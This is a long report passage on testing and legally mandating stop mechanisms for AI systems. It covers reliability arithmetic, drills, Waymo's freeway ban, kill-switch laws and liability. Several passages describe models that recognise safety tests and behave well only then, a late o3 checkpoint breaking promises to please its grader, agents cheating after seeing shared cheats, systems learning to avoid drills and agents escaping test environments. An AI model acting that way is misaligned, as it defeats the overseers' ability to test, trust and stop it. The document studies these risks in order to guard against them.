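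These numbers can be compared with the reliability that industry expects. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems such as a chemical plant's emergency shutdown, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). If a safety function is needed no more than once a year, its level depends on the chance that it fails when needed. If the function is used more often or continuously, its level depends on the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

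| Level | Chance of failure when needed | Clean trials to show this | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours to show this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Below 1 in 10 | 29 | Below 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 (34 years) |
| SIL 2 | Below 1 in 100 | 299 | Below 1 in 1 million | 3 million (340 years) |
| SIL 3 | Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | Below 1 in 10 million | 30 million (3,400 years) |
| SIL 4 | Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | Below 1 in 100 million | 300 million (34,000 years) |

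A software company could run 1,000 copies of a system at once and collect 300,000 hours of operation in less than two weeks. But the calculation assumes independent trials, and running 1,000 identical copies through the same simulated afternoon provides little more evidence than running one.

Passing 299 trials would not by itself qualify a stop function for SIL 2. IEC 61508 uses failure rates for hardware, which breaks at random. It treats software faults as systematic, because the same conditions will produce the same failure every time, and it prescribes design, review and testing methods to prevent them. If a neural network misreads a particular sign, that is a systematic fault. Repeating the test with the same sign reveals nothing new, so engineers have to vary the conditions.

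Engineers should also test the whole sequence from danger to safe state. If detection, the stop and the move to a safe state each work 99% of the time, and fail independently, all three work only 97% of the time. To show that the overall failure rate is below 1% by testing the steps separately, engineers would have to show that each step fails less than about one time in 300. That takes roughly 900 trials per step without a failure, compared with 299 for the whole sequence.

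Trials that involve people are much harder to collect. A firm that held one realistic drill a month would need almost 25 years to complete 299. Claims that staff will stop a system in time therefore rest on much less evidence than claims about an automatic cut-off. A safety case should give the number of trials behind each claim.

### When the tested system is no longer the one in use

The calculation also assumes that p stays the same, but an update to a learning system can change it. Automated testing can keep up with these updates to some extent. A company that releases a new version every five hours and runs one automated trial a minute could run 300 trials on each version, just enough for the 1% claim. It would need ten test environments running in parallel for the 0.1% claim.

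Frequent releases also make it more likely that a bad version will pass by luck. Suppose the stop fails 1% of the time in each of the 14 versions a company produces in three days, and the company releases any version that passes 299 trials without a failure. The chance that at least one of those versions reaches customers is about 50%.

A change in conditions can undermine the evidence even if the system stays the same. Suppose that agents share files with other agents in one of every 1,000 trials but in one of every 20 tasks after release. About three of 3,000 clean trials would then involve shared files, and three clean trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%. The overall failure rate after release could therefore be about 3%, although the trials seemed to show a rate below 0.1%. Vaid's agents, which rarely cheated until they saw an accepted cheat in a shared file, show how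 large such a difference can be.

Some systems behave differently under test. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency found that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and run their pollution controls fully only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. An AI model could acquire similar behaviour through training, without anyone intending it. The late o3 checkpoint broke its promise far more often when it had learned that its grader rewarded finished tasks. A model that detects signs of a safety test could therefore plausibly behave well only because of those signs.

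If a model recognises a share q of the tests and always behaves well in those, only the remaining trials provide evidence about its behaviour in use. The upper limit on the failure rate is then about:

3/((1 − q) × n)

If a model recognises 90% of its tests and always behaves safely in those, 3,000 trials without a failure put the upper limit on its failure rate elsewhere at 1% instead of 0.1%. If it recognises every test, the trials place no limit on that rate. Developers don't know what share of tests a model recognises, so more trials of the same kind may not help. It is safer to test a stop that works regardless of what the model does, such as cancelling its bank credentials.

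Safeguards that work as designed can also weaken through ordinary use. Carlucci and colleagues studied how this happens with a second method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM). Staff grant more exceptions, remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and review more code in the same number of hours. Each decision may be reasonable, but all of them reduce the margin for error. When the company replaces the model, the new model behaves differently overnight, while the monitors are still calibrated for the old one.

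A coding agent can also influence the tests. It writes tests and documentation, which later agents read and reviewers use to judge what is normal. If the agent has a consistent blind spot, its tests will probably share it. Reviewers often read the agent's explanation before or alongside its code, which makes them more likely to check whether the code does what the agent says than whether it is safe. Carlucci and colleagues did not measure how common these problems are inside companies.

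### Drills and planted faults

A stop control that nobody uses can break without anyone noticing. Engineers estimate the average chance that it is broken when needed as:

λ × T/2

Here λ is how often the control breaks unnoticed and T is the time between tests. The 2 is there because a fault is present, on average, for half the interval before a test finds it. If a control breaks once every ten years, the chance that it will fail when needed is 5% with a yearly test and about 0.4% with a monthly one. In IEC 61508 terms, more frequent testing alone would move the control from the SIL 1 range to the SIL 2 range.

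For a learning system, the number of updates between tests may matter more than the time between them. Suppose each update has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking the stop. A company that releases an update every five hours and holds a monthly drill makes about 144 updates between drills, so the stop would be broken about 7% of the time. The company should therefore test the stop automatically before every release and use the monthly drill to test people. A proposal in California would require a tested ability to shut systems down.

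A useful drill is unannounced to the staff on duty and measures how long they take to notice the problem, decide and act. It should also continue through the restart. Carlucci and colleagues suggest figures that auditors could track between drills, such as the time from alert to intervention, the share of agent activity that monitors cover, and the number and age of exceptions to the rules. A rising number of old exceptions can show, before any drill fails, that a safeguard is weakening.

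In fault injection, engineers deliberately cause a fault to see whether the system detects it and reaches a safe state. In 2011, Netflix described Chaos Monkey, a program that shut down the company's servers at random during working hours so that engineers had to build services that could survive losing one. A team could test the invoice agent by delaying the monitor's data by ten minutes, blocking the first stop command or cutting the connection to the bank halfway through a payment.

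Engineers need to inject the cause of a fault, not only its effect. Boeing injected only the effect in its simulator tests of the 737 MAX. The equivalent mistake with an AI agent that pays invoices would be to tell staff "the agent is making bad payments" and time how fast they press the stop button. Planting a false invoice for the agent to pay would also test whether staff notice the problem.

Planted faults represent only the kinds of faults that engineers have imagined. If a monitor catches 45 out of 50, its detection rate is 90% for faults of that kind but unknown for others. It helps if a separate team plants the faults, especially one that can use real incidents at other companies. Early trials should use a copy of the system, because a fault that spreads beyond the test can do damage.

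A system may also learn to avoid situations where people hold drills, just as the warehouse robot learned to stay indoors. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping drills out of the training data or by using an interruptible learning method. They should also vary the drills, or the system may learn to recognise them.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

Developers don't have to repeat every test after every update if they restrict what an update can change. Runtime assurance does this for physical machines. A firm could likewise keep the agent's bank limit and credentials under separate control, where no training run can alter them.

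The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a related approach for medical devices. Since 2022, American law has allowed a manufacturer to seek approval for a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The FDA's final 2024 guidance for AI-based devices divides the plan into a description of the intended changes, a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application as long as it follows the plan, but any other significant change needs one.

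A plan for software that detects abnormal heart rhythms might let the manufacturer retrain it on new patients' data if the new version still finds at least 95% of abnormal rhythms in a test set not used in training. Otherwise, the manufacturer has to keep the old version. The plan would not let the manufacturer start using the software to diagnose strokes.

This partly solves the problem of approvals going out of date, because the regulator approves a process and its limits instead of a single version. It works best when the manufacturer knows what it wants to improve and can measure the result. A general-purpose agent may gain abilities that nobody planned, such as finding a way out of its test environment, and no list of intended changes would include them. Even with the heart software, if the manufacturer checks 100 versions against the same test set and keeps the best, that version may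 have scored well partly by luck, so the test data need replacing from time to time.

A plan for an agent could instead limit its permissions. The developer could change the weights as often as it liked, provided that the agent's accounts and spending limit stayed the same and each version passed 299 automated stop tests. If a version failed, the previous version would stay in service. Any new permission would need a new review, even if the model had not changed.

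### Waymo's crash record and the freeway ban

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The company calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas (0.67 per million miles compared with 3.77). Crashes that killed or seriously injured someone were 95% less common, with about 3 compared with the 58 expected from human drivers.

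These are Waymo's own calculations, but the crash reports behind them are public and other researchers can repeat the analysis. Waymo raises the human rate because people don't report about a third of injury crashes to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%. Crashes in which an airbag inflated also fell by 82%, with no adjustment. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, did its own analysis of an earlier period. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* estimated that the cars had 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles.

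The record is good evidence that Waymo's cars have caused or suffered less harm on city streets than the average local driver would have. It excludes freeways because Waymo had driven too few miles on them for a comparison. It also combines all the software versions Waymo has used, so a recent version could be less safe without changing the total much. Waymo says that the record does not show whether its cars are safe enough, and that its safety case has to show this before each release.

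The record is also too short to establish how often the cars kill people. Even if they had driven all 271.3 million miles without a death, the 3/n rule would only show a rate below about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. Americans have roughly one road death per 100 million miles, so this would not yet prove that the cars cause fewer deaths per mile.

A low crash rate is weak evidence that a car fails safely, because a car that drives well may crash rarely even if it responds badly on the few occasions when something goes wrong. Waymo's trouble with closed freeway lanes is an example of such a weakness.

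| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents, cars pass ramp-closure signs and enter construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricts freeway driving again the next day |
| 16 June | Waymo begins to install new software |
| 25 June | Waymo begins to return cars to freeways |
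| 1 October to 6 November | Cars have eight more incidents in closed lanes |
| 6 November | A car tries to pass police who are slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway |
| 9 November | Cars have three more incidents in closed lanes |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files a recall over closed lanes, without a finished remedy |

The first restart had many features of a controlled one. Waymo told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the software had either failed to recognise construction zones or put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards. The new version recognised the zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a zone.

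The repair did not end the incidents. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts 11 between 1 October and 9 November, compared with 13 in April and May in Waymo's filing. The software may still have improved, but nobody can tell unless Waymo also discloses how many closures its cars passed correctly. If the cars met 100 closures in each period, the error rate fell only from 13% to 11%, but if they met 100 in the spring and 1,000 in the autumn, it fell from 13% to about 1%.

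An earlier repair raises a similar question. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus but set off again while its red lights were still flashing. Waymo updated the software, but Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that most of the known violations came after the update, and that NHTSA has opened an inquiry into whether the update failed. In both cases, Waymo could show much more easily that it had installed a repair than that the repair worked.

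California's ban on Waymo's freeway driving is evidence that an outside authority can stop part of an AI system quickly. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) acted six days after three Waymo cars entered a closure on Highway 101. Potter explains in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV changed Waymo's permit, and the company then withdrew from freeways in its other markets too. Its taxis kept running on city streets, where the evidence for their safety is strongest. The ban was easier to carry out because Waymo owns the cars and controls their software.

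In KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, a DMV spokesperson attributed the ban to Waymo's cars repeatedly entering zones where people were working, despite earlier corrections. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 autumn incidents, and the ban does not show that its cars are more dangerous than human drivers on freeways. Repeated entries are still a reasonable trigger, because 11 entries without an injury are compatible with a chance of injury as high as 24% per entry, and a regulator that waited for crash statistics to get worse would be waiting for someone to get hurt.

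Before it lets Waymo back on the freeways, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Potter reports no timeline for the decision. If the standard were fewer than one wrongful entry per 1,000 closures, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without a wrongful entry. Each would have to be at a different closure, because cars with the same software will often make the same mistake at the same cones, as seven did in one day in May. Waymo would also have to show that the new software still avoids other freeway hazards, since the June repair deliberately gave those hazards less weight.

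## Who may order a stop, and who answers when it fails?

California could bar Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways in November 2026 because those cars need a state permit, and the agency that issues the permit can change its terms. Most AI systems need no permit, so an official who wants to stop an agent that pays invoices or writes code has to find some other legal power, and few exist. Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found a binding stop requirement in only seven. The count included any rule that lets a public authority order a halt, obliges a company to carry one out, or requires a system that can be halted.

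### Four questions

Perez compares the rules by asking what can be stopped, who may stop it, what evidence justifies a stop, and whose knowledge counts in the decision. The answers are simple for an escalator. Anyone may press the red button to halt the stairs, and nobody needs expertise to see that a person is caught in the steps.

A stop button that anyone may press can still go unused. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Every rider was allowed to press the marked stop button, but none had the job of doing so, and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing it. He died ten days later.

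AI agents make it harder to decide who may order a stop and who is responsible when a stop fails. If a firm uses an agent to handle invoices, the firm, its bank and the company that runs the model can each halt a different part of the system. A supplier who receives a strange payment may be the first to notice a fault, but has no authority over any of those parts.

The seven binding laws give very different answers:

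| Law | What can be stopped | Who can act | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | A high-risk system in use, or the sale and supply of a system or general-purpose model | The firm using the system; national authorities and the European Commission for sale and supply | Risk to health, safety or rights, or a breach of the Act |
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | A system in operation | The head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to life or body |
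| Korea, Framework Act on AI (2026) | A service that breaches safety duties | The science minister | A breach found by an investigation |
| Vietnam, Law on AI (2025) | A system in operation or on the market | Developers, providers and state agencies | A serious incident |
| China, generative AI measures (2023) | Illegal output, or the whole service | Providers and regulators | Illegal content, or a refusal to correct it |
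| China, human-like AI measures (2026) | A service | Providers and regulators | A major security threat, or a refusal to correct faults |
| California AI Transparency Act | One customer's use of a system | The provider, or public lawyers through the courts | The customer has disabled the labelling of AI-made content |

Only the EU Act, Korea's older Act and Vietnam's law provide a way to stop a running system. California's law, at the other extreme, gives a provider 96 hours to revoke the licence of a customer who has altered a system so that it can't label its output, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

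The count of seven in forty somewhat understates what the law provides. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, and about a dozen are voluntary standards or company policies, which cannot bind anyone. Perez also left out laws on older activities that now use AI, such as driving. Texas, for example, requires officials to suspend, revoke or restrict the authorisation of an automated vehicle that is not in safe condition. Stop powers are therefore most common where a regulator licensed the activity before AI arrived. General-purpose agents, which can work in any industry, mostly fall outside those powers.

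None of the seven laws fully specifies how the companies involved should coordinate a stop, what evidence they must keep, or when they may restart the system. In July 2026, OpenAI restarted its hacking tests after it had repaired its software store but not its agents. This would not have broken a restart rule in any of the seven laws.

### The EU's stop button

The EU AI Act sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or act as safety parts in machinery. Article 14(4)(e) requires the provider to build in a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts the system "in a safe state". The provider must explain the oversight measures in its instructions. Under Article 26(5), the deployer (the firm that uses the system) must suspend it if following those instructions may still create a serious risk.

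No public authority can press this button. If a system breaks the rules and presents a risk, Article 79 instead lets national authorities require the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within a period they set, up to 15 working days. If the company does nothing, the authorities must restrict the system or remove it from the market themselves. Article 82 covers systems that comply with the rules but are still dangerous, and Article 83 covers persistent paperwork failures, such as missing technical documents.

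These powers extend to systems that customers already use, because the Act's definition of a recall includes disabling them. But they suit a faulty product better than a fast-moving agent. Fifteen working days is three weeks, while the attack on Hugging Face lasted about three days. An authority could set a much shorter deadline if it heard about the danger in time.

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model, the kind on which most agents run, to restrict, withdraw or recall it. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

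Not all of this applies yet. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new law, Regulation 2026/1744, revised the schedule for several of them. During the negotiations, the European Parliament and the member states supported the later dates in this table.

| Provision | Effect | Start |
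|---|---|---|
| Article 14(4)(e) | The provider builds in a stop | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment; 2 August 2028 for safety parts of regulated products |
| Article 26(5) | The deployer suspends a risky system | Same dates |
| Articles 79–83 | National authorities order correction, withdrawal or recall | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 93 | The Commission restricts or recalls a general-purpose model | 2 August 2026 |

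On that timetable, authorities have had their powers since August, but the duty to build a stop will not apply for at least another year. Until the design duties apply, authorities will have fewer breaches on which to base an order.

The definition of high-risk leaves a longer-lasting gap. An agent that pays suppliers or edits a company's code would usually not qualify, so nobody would have to give it a stop button even in 2028. The Commission could still act against the underlying model, but that would cut off all the model's other customers too.

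### Emergency powers in Asia

Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization has provided for "emergency shutdown" since 2020. The head of any central government agency may require developers, providers and users to activate it to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and they must comply unless they have good cause not to. As written, this is the most direct public power to order a stop in the survey.

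Perez doubts that the shutdown power could work in a real emergency, because the Act spreads it across the whole central government and creates no institution to use it. The science minister may only recommend that companies install a shutdown function, so an agency could order a company to activate one it never built. Korea's newer Framework Act on AI, in force since January 2026, mentions emergency shutdown once, in a provision that funds research into how to implement it, although officials had already held the power for years.

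Perez judges that Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, divides the work most completely. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. State agencies can also order a suspension when necessary, without waiting for the company to fail first.

The weakness is that a new system faces a stop only after a serious incident, when the damage has usually been done. Oddly, a system that was in use before the law took effect can face one because of risk alone. Such systems have 12 months to comply, or 18 in health care, education and finance, and during that time the authority can request a suspension if it finds that a system risks serious harm.

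China's rules mainly serve to control information. Under the 2023 measures, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop producing it, and regulators can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. Under the 2026 measures, which cover AI that imitates people, a provider that limits or stops its service because of a major security threat must store the records. Investigators would need them to find the cause.

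### American proposals

No American law on AI lets an official halt a running system. In Executive Order 14,409 of June 2026, President Trump asked officials to design a voluntary scheme under which developers could show the government new models up to 30 days before wider release. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the heads of leading AI companies signed in September, recommends controls and audits but does not mention halting a system. Because no AI law gave it the power to halt a system, the government used export controls to force the withdrawal of Fable 5.

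The most developed federal proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, which Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026 with one Republican cosponsor, Nathaniel Moran. The bill would require developers above a certain size to be able to stop a model from producing output, end a customer's access, suspend a particular pattern of use, and shut the whole system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these measures after an incident that meets the bill's definition.

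The range of measures is the bill's best feature. If officials could only shut everything down, they would have to wait for a danger that justified doing so. They can suspend one pattern of use on less evidence because doing so causes little disruption.

Feldgoise and colleagues point to two more kill-switch proposals, Senate bill S. 5417 and one from Representative Kean. The ban that Sanders and Casar proposed in September would go much further than any of these. None has become law, and unfinished bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

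California came closer in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". According to the bill's digest on Legiplex, they would have needed this ability before training began. The shutdown would have had to cover the training run, the model and every derivative the developer controlled. Developers would also have had to write down in advance when they would use it, and to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

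Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it judged models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that he revived parts of the bill two years later, after that summer's incidents.

State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed on 18 September, gave a state agency until 16 November to advise on whether several proposed changes to the law were feasible and likely to work. One proposal was to require a kill switch for the most advanced models, with an independent organisation checking "on an ongoing basis" that it works. None of the other stop requirements described here includes continual checks, although an update can break a stop mechanism.

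The agency consulted four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield, who studies the regulation of AI at Johns Hopkins University, and Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) sets out their main recommendations, published on 18 November:

- The state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment.
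- Companies would prepare verified protocols for containing and shutting down their models.
- The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- The state could cap "recursive self-improvement", in which a model designs its own successor without human input.

The new plan goes further than SB 1047, which left the decision to stop with the developer, by giving the state its own power to order a stop. But if a model has already helped to produce its successors, halting it leaves them running, and they may have the same fault. The cap on how fast companies build successors gives people time to find the fault before it spreads.

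The governor's summary does not define an emergency or name the official who would declare one. Legislators will have to settle both, and the earlier arithmetic on thresholds suggests that they should not require the official to be certain before declaring an emergency.

These are still recommendations, and Newsom leaves office in January. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) examines two bills introduced on 7 December. AB 1 would strengthen the state's existing safety law. SB 27, the more aggressive bill, would limit the computing power companies use for AI research and development and delay the use of new models for that work. Mowshowitz supports both but expects some very good objections to SB 27.

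A shutdown order also has to be carried out. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly and lawfully cut the power to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. Officials might not know where the system was running. In two recent events, backup power kept data centres running after they lost their connection to the grid.

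Colgan and colleagues think that if a company refused to act, the realistic route would be through the courts. They criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it. This criticism applies less to Lieu's bill and SB 1047, because both would require developers to have a working shutdown ready, though that helps only while the developer still controls the system.

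### Abuse of the power

A government that can halt any AI service in an emergency might also halt one it dislikes. China's rules show how easily such a power can be used for censorship, and the American government never published its June order against Anthropic. The fear of abuse is therefore reasonable even in a country with independent courts.

The lack of a stop law did not protect Anthropic, because officials used export controls instead. A good statute could make abuse harder by defining when officials may order a stop, requiring them to publish their reasons, and ending each order after a fixed time unless a judge extends it.

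American courts already work in a similar way. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but it normally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it. The party that requests the order must usually put up money to compensate anyone wrongly restrained. The federal government is exempt from this requirement, so a company that wins its case against a federal official may still bear the cost of the stop.

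Time limits can't remove the danger completely, because review comes after the order. A start-up whose only product goes offline for two weeks may lose its customers for good, even if a judge then finds that the government was wrong. Narrow measures also help, because a mistaken or abusive order does less damage if it suspends one feature than if it withdraws the whole model.

### Companies that judge their own triggers

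Leaving the decision to companies has the opposite fault. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary way of showing compliance with the AI Act, commits companies to withhold or withdraw a model whose risks are unacceptable. Loss of human control is one of the risks they must consider. But each company decides for itself which risks are acceptable, and it loses money if it stops.

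In the companies' defence, they can act within minutes and know their systems best. On 27 June 2026, only OpenAI had the alert about its hacking test, so a regulator with a kill switch would have had no reason to use it. A public power to stop a system is of little use without a right to the evidence, so Perez wants supervisors and independent evaluators to have enforceable access to it. Laws in California and New York that require companies to report serious incidents provide some of this evidence, but neither lets anyone halt the model afterwards.

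Outsiders' knowledge has even less legal weight. The people affected may notice the harm first, as Hugging Face did in July, or have evidence of a system's errors, as the defendants who challenged COMPAS did. Legislators could give these outsiders a right to report a danger to an authority that must answer within a set time. This right would be slower to use than the escalator's red button but harder to misuse.

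Vietnam's arrangement, in which companies have to act and the state can act if they don't, is probably the best model for deciding who orders a stop. Companies can act faster and know more, and the state's power makes them less tempted to wait. But the trigger should come before a serious incident, for example when an agent under test gains unauthorised internet access.

### Britain's refusal and systems out of reach

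In September 2026, members of the House of Lords asked the British government for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems. Lord Clement-Jones argued that regulators lacked the means to do so, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel backed a similar proposal in the House of Commons, according to hronika.info's *Лондон против экстренного рубильника для ИИ* (2026). The government refused, and the Cabinet Office said the country "cannot simply turn AI off", as quoted in Lloyd's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue AI* (2026).

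The UK government rejected a kill switch mainly because blocking a model in Britain would do little if the model stayed available elsewhere or someone abroad built another, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which cites the BBC. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who warns about the dangers of advanced AI, found the decision understandable. Monitor's *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026) reports that he thinks one country's switch can't work without cooperation from AI providers and the operators of the infrastructure they run on.

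Losing access to AI models has since become a concern in this argument too. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC in December that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). However, Britain can lose access without passing any law, as happened in June when Washington's order took Fable 5 offline worldwide. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports the related argument that British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology.

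How much a national switch achieves depends on the kind of danger. Suppose a faulty model runs on 100 servers and a government can shut down 90 of them. If each server independently causes an equal share of the harm, such as by giving bad medical advice to local patients, the shutdown prevents 90% of it. If an agent is trying to spread and any one server can restart the others, the shutdown only delays it. The British reasoning is strong when the danger is an agent that spreads, but it does not justify leaving a country unable to stop a faulty service used in its own hospitals.

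The developer's home country can do much more, because it can order the company to shut down servers anywhere. According to Newsom's order, 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are in California. A shutdown law there could affect users in most countries, which supports the case for the Californian plan but also gives everyone else a reason to want a say in it.

None of these laws can reach an open model once people have downloaded it, and SB 1047 covered only the copies a developer controlled. Perez found no stop provision for the chips that run models or the websites that distribute them. A government could order such a website to remove a dangerous model. That would slow the model's spread but not recall existing copies, so the only complete control over an open model is the decision whether to release it.

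International agreement would close part of the gap. In September 2026, the United States and China announced a channel for reporting AI incidents, but it does not oblige either country to stop anything. Until countries agree on more, a national power to order a stop will work well against services that a known company runs openly, but poorly against anything designed or able to hide.

### Who pays for a failed stop?

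When a stop fails, the victim usually has to show that somebody was at fault. The answer depends on where the stop broke down, and rules differ between countries, but the typical division is as follows:

| What went wrong | Who is most likely to answer for it |
|---|---|
| The system was supplied with a stop that did not work | The developer |
| The firm using the system switched off a safeguard or ignored the instructions | The deployer |
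| A trained operator had time to stop the system and did nothing | The operator, and usually the employer as well |
| Someone removed the safeguards from an open model | Whoever changed the model, if anyone can find them |
| An official ordered a stop that turned out to be needless | Often nobody |

A deployer can't pass the blame to the software. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

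American judges have a well-known test for whether someone was careless, from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. If B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss, leaving it out is negligent when:

B < P × L

Suppose a firm's agent works on customers' databases and has a 1% chance each year of destroying records worth €5 million, an expected loss of €50,000 a year. A stop that reliably prevents this costs only €20,000 a year, so the firm is negligent if it doesn't install one. If the chance were 0.2%, the expected loss would be €10,000, and the firm could reasonably go without the stop.

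*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, argues that without agreed safety standards, courts face greater uncertainty about who is liable. It also warns that legal protections written for makers of traditional military equipment can shield AI companies when their models fail, even if the companies should have foreseen the risk.

European law is moving away from requiring proof of carelessness. A new Product Liability Directive covers software and other products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer is liable if a defect injures someone or damages their property, even if it wasn't careless. Courts can take into account a product's ability to keep learning after sale, and the manufacturer stays responsible for updates under its control. These rules suit a model that changes every five hours. But only individuals can claim compensation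 under the directive, and not for purely financial losses, so a firm whose agent empties its account has to rely on its contract or prove negligence. The directive also excludes free open-source software that people supply outside a business.

Liability also affects when a company will stop a system before an accident. In the earlier $500 million example, a company that bore only a tenth of the harm had reason to wait until the danger was 12.5% likely. If the law made it pay for half the harm, its threshold would fall to 2.5%. If it had to pay for everything, its threshold would be 1.25%, which is the right one for society. The effect disappears when the harm exceeds the company's wealth and insurance, because nobody can collect the rest. Liability therefore can't replace a power to order a stop when the risk is catastrophic.

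Needless stops receive far less legal attention. A company that suspends its own service may owe its customers compensation, depending on the contract. When an American federal official orders the stop, the government is generally immune from claims over decisions that involve judgement, "whether or not the discretion involved be abused". This protects careless officials as well as those who act on good evidence that later proves wrong. Protecting the latter is desirable if people are to stop systems at the right threshold. A public fund that compensated companies for mistaken stops would keep that protection and give the government a reason to be careful.

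### The person nearest the controls

Blame can also fall on someone who could not have prevented the accident. In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this the "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the human nearest an automated system may absorb the blame and protect the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

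One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. They made serious mistakes, but automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, and they had to take over in the middle of a confusing failure. The people who ran British Post Office branches and were wrongly prosecuted are an even clearer case, because they did not control the faulty accounting software.

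The Uber crash in Tempe shows how unevenly the law can divide blame. In 2019, prosecutors decided they had no basis for criminal charges against the company. They charged only the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly to blame, but the company had removed other safeguards and relied on her attention.

A civil jury can divide responsibility between a driver and a manufacturer. In August 2025, a Miami jury ruled on a fatal 2019 crash in which a driver using Tesla's Autopilot had reached for a dropped phone. It held the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, because Tesla's system had let people stop paying attention. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla contested the verdict.

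Stop laws could easily create new crumple zones. A firm that names one clerk who may halt its agents gains a clear line of authority, but also someone to blame. Article 26 of the EU AI Act offers some protection by requiring deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A firm that gives a clerk 400 alerts an hour has failed to provide that support, and this should count against the firm.

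Britain refused a general kill switch but has legislated for self-driving cars. Under its Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat can't be prosecuted for how an authorised car drives itself. A company has to take responsibility for the driving instead. Before the person has to take over, the car must give a warning and allow time to respond, and the immunity lasts through that period. Legislators could apply the same rule to AI agents, so that a clerk would answer for failing to stop one only if the firm had provided the time, information and authority to do so.

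## What do developers' safety frameworks promise, and who checks them?

An official with the power to stop an AI system still needs evidence that it is dangerous, and often only the developer has that evidence. Developers publish safety frameworks partly to show outsiders how they will look for danger and respond to it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces the first such framework to Anthropic in 2023 and lists twelve developers that had one by 2025.

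### What an outsider should be able to learn

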